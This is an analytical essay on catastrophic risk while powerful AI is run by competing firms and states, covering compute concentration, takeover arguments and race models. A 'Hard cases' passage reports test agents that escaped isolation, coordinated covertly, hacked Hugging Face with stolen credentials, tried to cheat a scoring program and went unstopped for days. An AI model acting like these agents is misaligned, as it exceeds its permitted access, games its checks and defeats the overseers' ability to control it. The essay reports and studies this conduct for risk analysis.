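# Risks of the period when capable AI is controlled by competing human firms and states

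## What the period is and who controls capable AI now

The period of human-controlled AI is the time when AI is capable enough to shift power between people but still acts for the firms and states that run it. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns a later time, when AI systems might pursue their own aims. Some writers worry more about the earlier period, when very capable systems carry out the orders of competing companies and of governments that distrust one another.

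The period begins when having or lacking AI starts to determine who can coerce or outcompete whom. This has already happened in computer security. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models can now find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems unless sufficient safeguards stop them. The length of the period also matters, because some of its dangers are state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, and others are step risks, which occur once, during the transition to the next situation.

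The period ends when AI becomes independent, meaning that it pursues aims its operators did not set and cannot reliably stop it from pursuing. Gardels reports in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this change a "loss-of-control transition" and says such transitions are not sharp. Russell also describes an earlier, harder-to-see point when the time left before loss of control becomes shorter than the time people need to learn how to prevent it. Most of the people he talks to think that point has passed.

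### Obedient AI and the people it is used on

An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operator wants, whatever that is. It can still make mistakes, because the definition only requires it to try. The definition also doesn't require it to consider anyone other than the operator. If a government wants to find its critics and ruin them with tax audits, an intent-aligned system will try to find them and draw up the audits, and better alignment makes it more useful for this purpose.

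In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives the example of AI tax agents that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government sent them after its political opponents. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out such orders, and some of those people refuse or talk to a newspaper. An obedient AI system removes that check even if the law stays the same.

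One reply is to build systems that refuse to take part in a power grab. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a passage to this effect. Barak shares the aim but expects the method to fail. A model working in a classified facility cannot check the news or consult people outside, so it rarely has the context to tell a power grab from ordinary business, and users in such settings will press for models that refuse less. Barak also objects on principle to an AI that decides for itself when to leak state secrets. There is a trade-off, because an AI that defies the people running it is somewhat more independent, even if its developer intended this. Barak would rather give strong AI to oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens so that they can watch what the government does. This works only if they can get models nearly as good as the government's.

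People often discuss this danger together with others that have different causes and remedies. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class any deliberate harm by states, corporations or individuals as misuse, and note that in such cases the AI "may function exactly as designed". This covers both a lone criminal who uses a model to write malware and a state that uses one to hunt dissidents. But the law works against the criminal, who also usually lacks large amounts of computing power. Governments can also restrict criminals' access to strong models, though each such restriction concentrates those models among fewer people. Barak regards this tension between control and distribution as central, because a measure against one danger can worsen the other.

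In a loss of control, an AI system does harm that its operators did not want. Better intent alignment lowers that risk, but it does not protect people whom a system targets on its operators' orders.

People may also cede decisions to AI gradually, without a ruler ordering it or a single incident marking the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls the extreme outcome permanent human disempowerment, and adds that delegation alone does not amount to it. People can take back the authority they delegate as long as they keep effective decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. In the danger particular to human-controlled AI, some people keep control of the systems throughout, while everyone else loses influence.

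### Who holds capable AI in December 2026

The strongest models come from American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their best models are closed, meaning that each runs on servers the company controls, and the company can monitor or refuse customers' requests. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, and the developer cannot take them back. Nearly all of the largest and best open-weight models are Chinese, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* summarises. The main Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and the Chinese state supports all four, partly through a fund of about $8 billion.

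The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures in days how far open-weight models lag closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counts the days between its release and that of the earliest public closed model with an equal or better score on a fixed index of benchmarks. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that, by this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, because nobody had released a better open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index that day with 368 points to Kimi's 337. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

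Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capability index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

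Although the lag is short, not everyone can run the best open model. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that the configuration the nonprofit Mozilla lists for serving it uses 64 or more AI chips. Most people who download it cannot run it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used. These comparisons also cover only public models. The leading firms keep other models for research, and outsiders cannot tell how far open models lag behind those.

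Computing power is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, so it depends on companies it also competes with.

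The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. The researchers Grunewald and Fist, whom Epoch AI cites, estimate with significant uncertainty that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. Epoch doubts that smuggling adds up to the millions of chips China would need to come much closer to the American companies.

The gap is wider still between single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Its computing capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of well over a million H100s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked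 by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18% of the power but only 7% of the computing capacity because Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow but not to close this decade, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

### What governments can demand

Companies own and run most of this equipment, but governments have several ways to direct them. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to accept defence contracts and prioritise them over other orders. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Both governments also influence what firms may buy and sell. Tighter US export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip led to a pause in the company's official exports to China. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting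 the AI chip market in two* cites a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips.

Firms can resist government restrictions on AI. In late July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, as @IT recounts. Legal limits on the state's own use of AI are a weaker check. Barak points out in Windows on Theory that the laws restraining government do not account for what AI can do, and that legislatures and courts have adapted to it more slowly than the executive.

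### Hard cases

In July 2026, without orders from any person, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than its public products. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. By 8 July, agents running on an unreleased research model had found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal software server. They also regained internet access, and over the next days they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used this message board and 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by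 the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

It is less clear whether the agents had aims of their own. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' written reasoning suggests that they most often joined to learn how the scoring program worked and trick it into accepting a cheat. The effort was pointless because most agents already had the answers, and OpenAI's version of the program did not perform the check they were trying to defeat. This behavior resembles what Barak calls bounded misalignment, in which a model goes wrong while pursuing its assigned task and has no unrelated goal.

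OpenAI describes some agents that stopped working on their own exercises and gathered access and credentials for the "collective", an aim no operator had set. One agent paused because it reasoned that its instructions did not extend to an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI was late to stop the agents. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity in May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know what it meant. They had the server rebuilt, and the agents soon had a new message board on it. The company started halting the test runs only after an alert on 19 July, and it later quarantined the model. The evidence supports the conclusion that these agents met the definition of independent AI for about eleven days, in part of what they did. Gardels takes the episode as a sign that the loss-of-control transition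 has begun, which is a broader conclusion than the evidence supports.

An official who approves every AI recommendation unread poses the reverse problem, because he has full formal control but may have no actual control. Suppose an officer signs arrest lists that a system draws up. His signature changes nothing, because the same people would be jailed if he stayed at home. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for harmless delegation help to sort such cases. If the officer can still say no, and the agency could find out that the lists were bad and replace the system, then people have control that they are not using. Otherwise the signature is a formality. It also matters whom the system serves, though the officer cannot tell this from where he sits. If it faithfully follows the agency's leaders, unread approval adds to their power, because an officer who might once have refused no longer reads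 the lists. If it has drifted from what the leaders want, nobody can notice.

A firm acting under state orders still fits the definition, because people still direct the AI, but the orders reduce the number of actors who decide independently how it is used. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai compete for customers, but they count as one actor on any matter where Beijing can command all four. American firms would be in a similar position if Washington used its emergency powers on them together. Much depends on how binding the order is, since a firm can decline state funding to avoid its conditions but has no such way out of a legal command. State control over several firms matters for the risk of power concentration, in which a small group gains the ability to decide for everyone else without effective checks. It also makes it less clear who counts as a model's "operator", because a model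 that does exactly what a company's engineers want may be serving a ministry that gave them their instructions.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation between AI and human control as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand. A widening gap does not by itself prove that control has failed, and no known value of G marks the end of human control. The gap also differs from system to system. While one of OpenAI's research models was attacking outside servers, the company's public products kept working normally. The period of human-controlled AI and the period of independent AI can therefore overlap, even within one company,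 with no sharp boundary between them.

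## The argument that this period is especially dangerous

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, thinks AI will do the most harm while people still direct it. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel and the alignment researcher Seth Herd have made related arguments. All three think the danger comes from people pursuing ordinary human aims with very powerful tools, but they expect different disasters.

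### Gawdat, Goertzel and Herd

In August 2025 Gawdat told the podcaster Steven Bartlett to expect 12 to 15 bad years, with a clear decline from 2027. He called this a "human-induced dystopia using AI" (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!*, 2025). He argues that every technology magnifies abilities people already have, as a car magnifies how far they can travel, and that AI will magnify the harm they do because their values are bad. Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027* reports that he compares AI to a hammer, saying nobody can design one that drives nails but cannot kill. He therefore wants governments to regulate how people use AI rather than AI itself.

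Gawdat expects a few firms and states to gain far more power than before, while cheap technology lets small groups hurt them. He gives the example of the Houthis in Yemen, who use drones costing about $3,000 against American ships and aircraft worth hundreds of millions. In his account, the powerful watch everyone and punish people who do not comply, because they can't tell where the next threat will come from. They also race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) and try to keep others from getting it. He expects the dangerous period to end when one power gives AI control of its arsenal and its rivals have to do the same or lose.

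Gawdat's dates have little support. When Bartlett asked why the decline would start in 2027, Gawdat talked about lenders who profit from war and armies that use up old weapons so they can buy new ones. That might explain why the world is violent, but not why the decline would start that year. He gave the same diagnosis in a second interview in June 2026. According to the episode description of The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), the most dangerous thing about AI is the people in charge of it.

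In a debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel makes the narrower claim that the biggest risks lie between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. During that period, he says, many people will be trying to control these systems "to achieve their human goals". He thinks the two realistic possibilities are that groups in every country each have their own AGI, or that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each control a large one. He considers a democratic world government that sets the pace a nice idea, but sees no prospect of it in the next few years.

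Goertzel prefers the first possibility, and he has a stake in it because he leads SingularityNET, a project to build decentralised AI. He told Shapira that he would speed up all AI research if he could, partly because he believes his own group would still arrive first. His worry about corporations and armies predates the current models. In an earlier Big Think video, *The biggest A.I. risks*, he complains that a few large companies with close ties to a few governments hold much of the world's data and AI capacity. He also says he would rather see superintelligence develop from an AGI that had been used in medicine and elder care than from one that began as a spy system, a coordinator of killer drones or an advertising agency. On this view, selfish uses of AI do harm now and also shape the AI that comes later.

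Herd's 2024 argument is the bleakest, because in it disaster happens even after engineers solve intent alignment. He expects the first AGIs to take orders, since obedience seems easier to build than good values and the people running AGI projects like power. The first owner could in principle use its AGI to stop anyone else from building one, but Herd doubts that it would. He thinks progress will probably be gradual, so an early AGI would have to use fairly conventional methods, such as hacking rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. A partly successful attempt could escalate to nuclear war, and the owner might not dare to try.

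The number of owners therefore grows. Any owner can order its AI to hide, improve itself and take over once it is strong enough. Herd thinks that attack is easier than defence at this level of technology, so whoever moves first probably wins. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. Herd published the argument partly hoping that someone would refute it. After debating it with readers, he thought that a handful of governments could coexist with such AI for a while, though not indefinitely. He hoped that leaders who had talked to a superhuman AI would agree to stop its spread.

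### The argument in premises

Most of what the three believe fits into five premises:

1. AI multiplies what its owners can do.
2. The owners' interests conflict.
3. The restraints that usually limit powerful people weaken.
4. The resulting harm is severe or lasting.
5. What follows the period is less dangerous.

The first four premises, if true, make the period dangerous. The fifth is necessary only for the conclusion that the period is more dangerous than the time after it. Gawdat clearly accepts the fifth and Goertzel accepts it with conditions, while Herd's argument does not depend on it.

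One objection to the first premise is that AI multiplies everybody's abilities. If two rivals both become ten times as capable, neither gains on the other, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will leave its competitors far behind. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that an owner of AI will gain an advantage over the public, because few people can run the best open models. Equal gains can also make everyone less safe, just as a quarrel between two evenly matched men is more likely to end in a death if both have pistols than if they use their fists.

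Whether the pistol comparison is fair depends on the balance between attack and defence, and Herd's readers disagreed with him about that balance. One thought that biotechnology came closest to giving attackers so large an advantage and doubted that other fields were like it. Another found a contradiction in the argument. For the first attack to win, it must disable every rival and keep new ones from appearing. If that is possible, the first owner could have done it before AGI spread. If it isn't, the attacker has not won, because somebody else will build another AGI. A defender of the argument answered that an attack can be possible but difficult and bloody, so a cautious owner puts it off. This answer removes the contradiction, but the argument then depends on the early owners holding back and a later one attacking.

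More owners make that sequence more likely, at least on simple assumptions. If each owner independently has a 0.5% chance of attacking in any year, the yearly risk of an attack is 2.0% with four owners and 9.5% with twenty. But owners watch each other, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. Another of Herd's readers argued that deterrence gets stronger as the number of armed parties grows, because an aggressor has to reckon with all the others. The nine countries with nuclear weapons have avoided nuclear war with one another, which is encouraging. However, deterrence requires victims who can still retaliate after a first strike, and Herd's attacker would plan to prevent any retaliation.

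The second premise is true of firms that want the same customers and states that want the same territory, but none of them wants a catastrophe. Gawdat himself cites nuclear non-proliferation agreements and the particle physics laboratory CERN as cases in which countries acted on a common interest. Herd's readers added that each rival would have superhuman advice. If an all-out contest would clearly end in disaster and cooperation was possible, a competent AI adviser would point this out to each of them.

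This may be the best objection to Herd, because it follows from his own assumption that the systems are capable and do what their owners intend. No owner intends to die in a war it could have avoided. But many dangerous contests don't result from ignorance. Each side may know that mutual restraint is best but have no way to check whether the other is restraining itself, and advice alone doesn't provide one. A leader can also ask an AI for a plan to win and ignore the warning that comes with it. AI could also help with verification, which would make the objection much stronger.

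### Weaker restraints and lasting harm

The third premise is that rulers and companies are restrained by their need for other people's cooperation, and that AI weakens this restraint. Barak's obedient tax agents replace officials who could refuse an order or talk to a newspaper. Gawdat makes a similar point about workers, who can strike or leave. He told Bartlett that his new company, made up of a few people and many AI systems, would once have needed 350 software developers. People who live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, cannot bargain for more by withholding their work.

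Bartlett objected that new kinds of work appear. When coal became cheaper, people found more uses for trains and the coal industry grew, and AI might likewise increase demand for live events and human company. Gawdat replied that the customers of such businesses earn their money in jobs that AI will take. They didn't settle the question, but the argument about power depends less on the number of jobs than on whether a government could still function if many people refused to serve it. Soldiers, prison guards and repair crews do physical work, so a government needs their cooperation until robots can replace them. In 2025 Gawdat expected robots to be able to replace human physical strength in three to five years.

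Developers can also build models that refuse some orders, and citizens can use AI to watch their government. Both can limit the power of AI's owners, but the owners have a say in whether these safeguards exist. An owner who replaces an obedient system with one that answers to the public loses power. If engineers learn to build obedient systems first, the people those systems serve will have a reason to resist the switch.

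The fourth premise is lock-in, meaning that AI makes bad rule very hard to reverse. Most abuses of power end, because dictators die and dominant companies lose their lead. Gawdat's own forecast has an end date, so his dystopia, however cruel, is much less bad than extinction. Putting the two in the same class requires evidence of lock-in. One reason to expect it is that obedient AI systems don't retire, change sides or take bribes, so a regime that runs on them might survive events that used to bring regimes down. But the regime would still have to choose a successor, buy chips and withstand foreign rivals, and nobody has yet governed this way long enough to provide evidence.

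### What comes after

Gawdat's optimism rests on the fifth premise, which he defends with what he calls the minimum energy principle. He argues that intelligence brings order to chaos and that more intelligent beings waste less. Killing a million people wastes explosives, money and lives, so he concludes that a superintelligent AI would not do it. He also thinks such an AI would reject an order to reduce humanity from seven billion people to one, because any smart person would see that the objective was wrong.

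Bartlett asked whether an AI devoted to efficiency would then object to his having children or burdening the health service. Gawdat answered that life creates abundance by producing more life. This does not resolve the objection, because waste is relative to a purpose. A farmer can clear a forest with very little waste. If an AI's purpose does not include people, efficiency gives it no reason to spare the land and energy they use.

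Goertzel thinks the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, is misleading. He argues that developers don't pick minds at random, any more than parents raise random children, so what matters is which combinations of intelligence and goals they are likely to build. He has worked out a mathematical argument that an AGI that starts out compassionate and has the right design will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. He says he has tried to find a similar argument that an AGI that starts out nasty will become kind, but has not found one.

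That admission gives anyone who accepts the first three premises a reason to doubt the fifth. If a system's starting character tends to persist, independent AI is safe only if the people who controlled its predecessors built them well, and those are the same people whose wealth and rivalries make the earlier period dangerous. Gawdat's and Goertzel's arguments alone don't establish that the earlier period is more dangerous than the later one. Evidence from tests of actual systems also bears on that comparison.

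### What "especially dangerous" could mean

A period can be especially dangerous because disaster is more likely in any given year, more likely over the whole period, or more severe if it happens. These measures can rank periods differently. Ten years with a 2% risk of disaster each year carry a total risk of 18.3%. A single week with a 10% risk is far more dangerous while it lasts, but its total risk is lower. Someone might also reasonably fear a 1% chance of extinction more than a 50% chance of ten years of harsh surveillance.

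Gawdat thinks a bad but temporary outcome is nearly certain. The disaster Herd describes could be permanent, and its yearly probability rises as AGI spreads. Goertzel agrees with the inventor Ray Kurzweil that human-level AI will arrive around 2029, but expects what follows to happen sooner than Kurzweil's date of 2045. On Goertzel's schedule the dangerous period is short, so it could have the highest risk per year without having the highest total risk.

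### State risk, step risk and the length of the period

State risks build up over time, while step risks come with a transition. The distinction seems to originate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. An asteroid strike is a state risk because, without a way to deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk doesn't generally grow with the time the step takes, so there is no presumption for either hurrying or delaying the step.

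The period of human-controlled AI has both. War between AI-equipped states and seizure of power by a ruler are state risks, because every further year offers another opportunity. The change to independent AI is a step. If h is the yearly risk, T the number of years and q the risk of the step that ends the period, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T × (1 − q).

The term (1 − h)^T is the chance of getting through all T years, and (1 − q) is the chance of then surviving the step. Suppose the yearly risk is 2%. If the period lasts two years and ends with a hurried step that has a 20% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.98² × 0.80, or 23.2%. If it lasts ten years and people use the time to cut the risk of the step to 5%, the total is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.95, or 22.4%. These numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off between more years of risk and a safer step.

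The totals are nearly equal, but the sources of risk differ. In the two-year case, about 4 percentage points come from the period and 19 from the step. In the ten-year case, about 18 come from the period and 4 from the step. Someone could therefore call the period of human-controlled AI the most dangerous part of the transition in the ten-year case and a minor part in the two-year case, even though its annual risk is the same in both.

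A small change in the yearly risk is enough to reverse which course is safer:

| Yearly risk | Two years, then a 20% step | Ten years, then a 5% step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.6% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| 3% | 24.7% | 29.9% |

The two courses are equally dangerous at a yearly risk of about 2.1%. Nobody can estimate the real yearly risk to within a percentage point, so the formula can't be used to decide whether to hurry. It does show that waiting another year is worthwhile only if the wait reduces the risk of the step by more than the year adds. At a yearly risk of 2%, a year's delay has to bring a 20% risk from the step below 18.4%, which sounds feasible. A 5% risk has to fall below 3.1%, which means removing over a third of that risk in twelve months.

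If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining step risk every year, waiting lowers the total risk only while the step risk is above about 17%. The threshold is lower when waiting is less risky. It is about 9% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 1% if the yearly risk is 0.1%.

These thresholds matter for rivalry because a government that fears conquest counts its own fall as a disaster, even if humanity would survive it. It therefore sees a higher yearly risk than humanity as a whole faces, and will accept a more dangerous step to leave this period. Suppose humanity's yearly risk is 0.1%, the threatened government's is 1%, and a new safety method cuts the step risk from 12% to 8%. The method makes the world more dangerous, because the government would have waited at 12% but goes ahead at 8%, when everyone else would be better off waiting until the risk was near 1%.

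Deliberately lengthening the period may also be harder than it seems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the date at which AI reaches a given capability when a constant share of growing resources goes to research. Under this formula, halving the share delays any milestone by less than the time the resources take to double, so if they double every year, the delay is less than a year.

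The formula for total risk makes three simplifications that affect the argument. It assumes that h stays the same from year to year, while in Herd's account h rises with the number of owners. It treats q as independent of the preceding years, although on Goertzel's view those years determine what kind of AI emerges from them. It also assumes that the period has a definite end. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), Barak expects no single "AGI moment" and no clear gap between AI that can do expert research by itself and powerful agents in wide use. If he is right, the transition will happen in many small steps, some of them while most AI is still under control. People could learn from the early steps but would have no obvious point at which to stop and check.

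Bostrom has since considered the timing question from the standpoint of people alive now, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Such a pause would leave very capable systems in the hands of whoever had built them, so its safety depends on what they and their rivals do in the meantime. Bostrom notes in an online version of the paper that he does not analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, so his results don't settle the choice in the table.

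### Whether faster progress lowers the risk

Hurrying through a dangerous period might make a catastrophe less likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model this idea mathematically in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They consider only existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The hazard rate δ(A) is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time at technology level A, if none has happened yet. The cumulative risk X is the hazard rate added up over all time, and the chance that civilisation never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X).

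They then add up the hazard over levels of technology and not over years:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances when it is at level A. Because speed is in the denominator, passing through a dangerous range twice as fast halves the risk accumulated there. A range that takes ten years at a constant hazard of 0.02 a year carries an 18.1% chance of catastrophe. If it takes five years, the chance is 9.5%. Acceleration may raise the hazard next year, because more dangerous technology arrives sooner, and still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens.

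The result holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible by making X finite. Stopping permanently at a dangerous level doesn't prevent catastrophe either, because the hazard never goes away. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 13%.

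The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized people for usually asserting, without much argument, that humanity is living through a temporary "time of perils". Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention this criticism and offer an economic reason to believe the danger is temporary. In their model, a planner can give up some consumption to make society safer. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive is worth more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard can therefore rise at first and later fall, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve.

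The model's weak point, when applied to human-controlled AI, is its assumption that a single planner weighs safety against consumption for the whole society. No such planner exists in this period. A company that gives up revenue for safety bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with its competitors. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this kind of failure, and give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule however fast technology grows. The hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x, the part that safety policy controls, shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk totals 2 and civilisation has a 13.5% chance of surviving for good. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance is zero.

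Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, including the means of defence. AI in 2026 looks more like the example above than like this balanced acceleration, because faster models do not make legislatures or courts faster.

The model so far contains only state risk. In slides on *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider dangers that come from the act of developing something, such as running an experiment in a virology laboratory or building an AI whose effects nobody knows beforehand. They write this hazard as Ȧ^ζ × f(A, x), where f is the danger of each discovery under a given policy and ζ describes how the danger grows with speed. If ζ is 1, the pace does not directly change the total risk, because the same experiments happen sooner at the same risk each. If ζ is above 1, experiments are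 more dangerous when many run at once than when they run one after another, so moving faster raises the total risk unless policy responds. ζ could exceed 1 for AI, because a laboratory that tests several new systems at once has fewer people to examine each and less time to learn from the last accident.

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate can be finite where faster experimentation makes each experiment more dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The model therefore doesn't support a permanent halt, though it gives little support to the present pace, because competing firms and states don't choose their speed to minimise anyone's total risk.

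## Why competing firms may take more risk than any of them wants

A firm that develops AI faster than its rivals keeps most of the reward, but a catastrophe would also hit its rivals and everyone else. Suppose three firms each expect future profits of $100 billion. A firm that speeds up takes $5 billion from the other two but adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out all three. Speeding up pays for the first firm to do it, because a 97% chance of $105 billion is worth $101.9 billion. It also pays if the other two have already sped up, because the firm can then win back the $5 billion it lost to them. Once all three have sped up, the gains cancel out, and each firm is back at $100 billion but with a 9% chance of losing it.

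The firms in this example go too fast for two reasons. Each ignores what its rivals would lose in a disaster, and each counts the profit it takes from them as a gain. They also ignore the public's losses, which would be much larger.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this problem as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The variable e stands for enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

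If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest possible capability, n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

Information about rivals makes this race more dangerous, a result the three found surprising. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity. A team with a big lead can be more careful, but most leads are small. In the same example, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Adding teams usually increases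 the danger too, except when enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the danger falls because the winner of a larger field is likely to be more capable and needs fewer shortcuts.

Each team in this model chooses once, so no team can slow down and wait to see whether the others follow. Two 2026 models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let teams do this.

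### When two firms slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (an all-out race) at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can arrive at any time, and its hazard rate rises or stays level as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, with α larger than β.

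The firms can race or pace themselves, moving at speed g so that safety keeps up. Their choice depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make racing as valuable to them as it is under the actual, changing rate. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

When the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms race because the gain outweighs the danger. Compared with pacing, racing adds 0.5 to a firm's capability per unit of time, and when both firms race, their profits also grow faster by 0.5. When the hazard is above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium, a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its own growth, worth 0.5 × 2, or 1, so above that level it is better off slowing down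 briefly even by itself.

Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, yet they can get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh calculate an example with an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows down, but its rival keeps racing and catches up, so the firm starts racing again. Its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. Even this 1.5% loss is enough to deter it from slowing down first.

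A higher hazard makes even a firm that cares only about itself more cautious, because the disaster would end its own profits. But the firms ignore any danger that is small compared with their profits, which leaves the public exposed. In the example, a constant hazard of 0.4 is too low to slow the firms down, so they race forever and the disaster eventually happens. Faster safety research makes restraint easier by reducing what a firm gains from running ahead of that research. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

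Even a high hazard does not guarantee that firms slow down. If safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period without growth while the danger continues.

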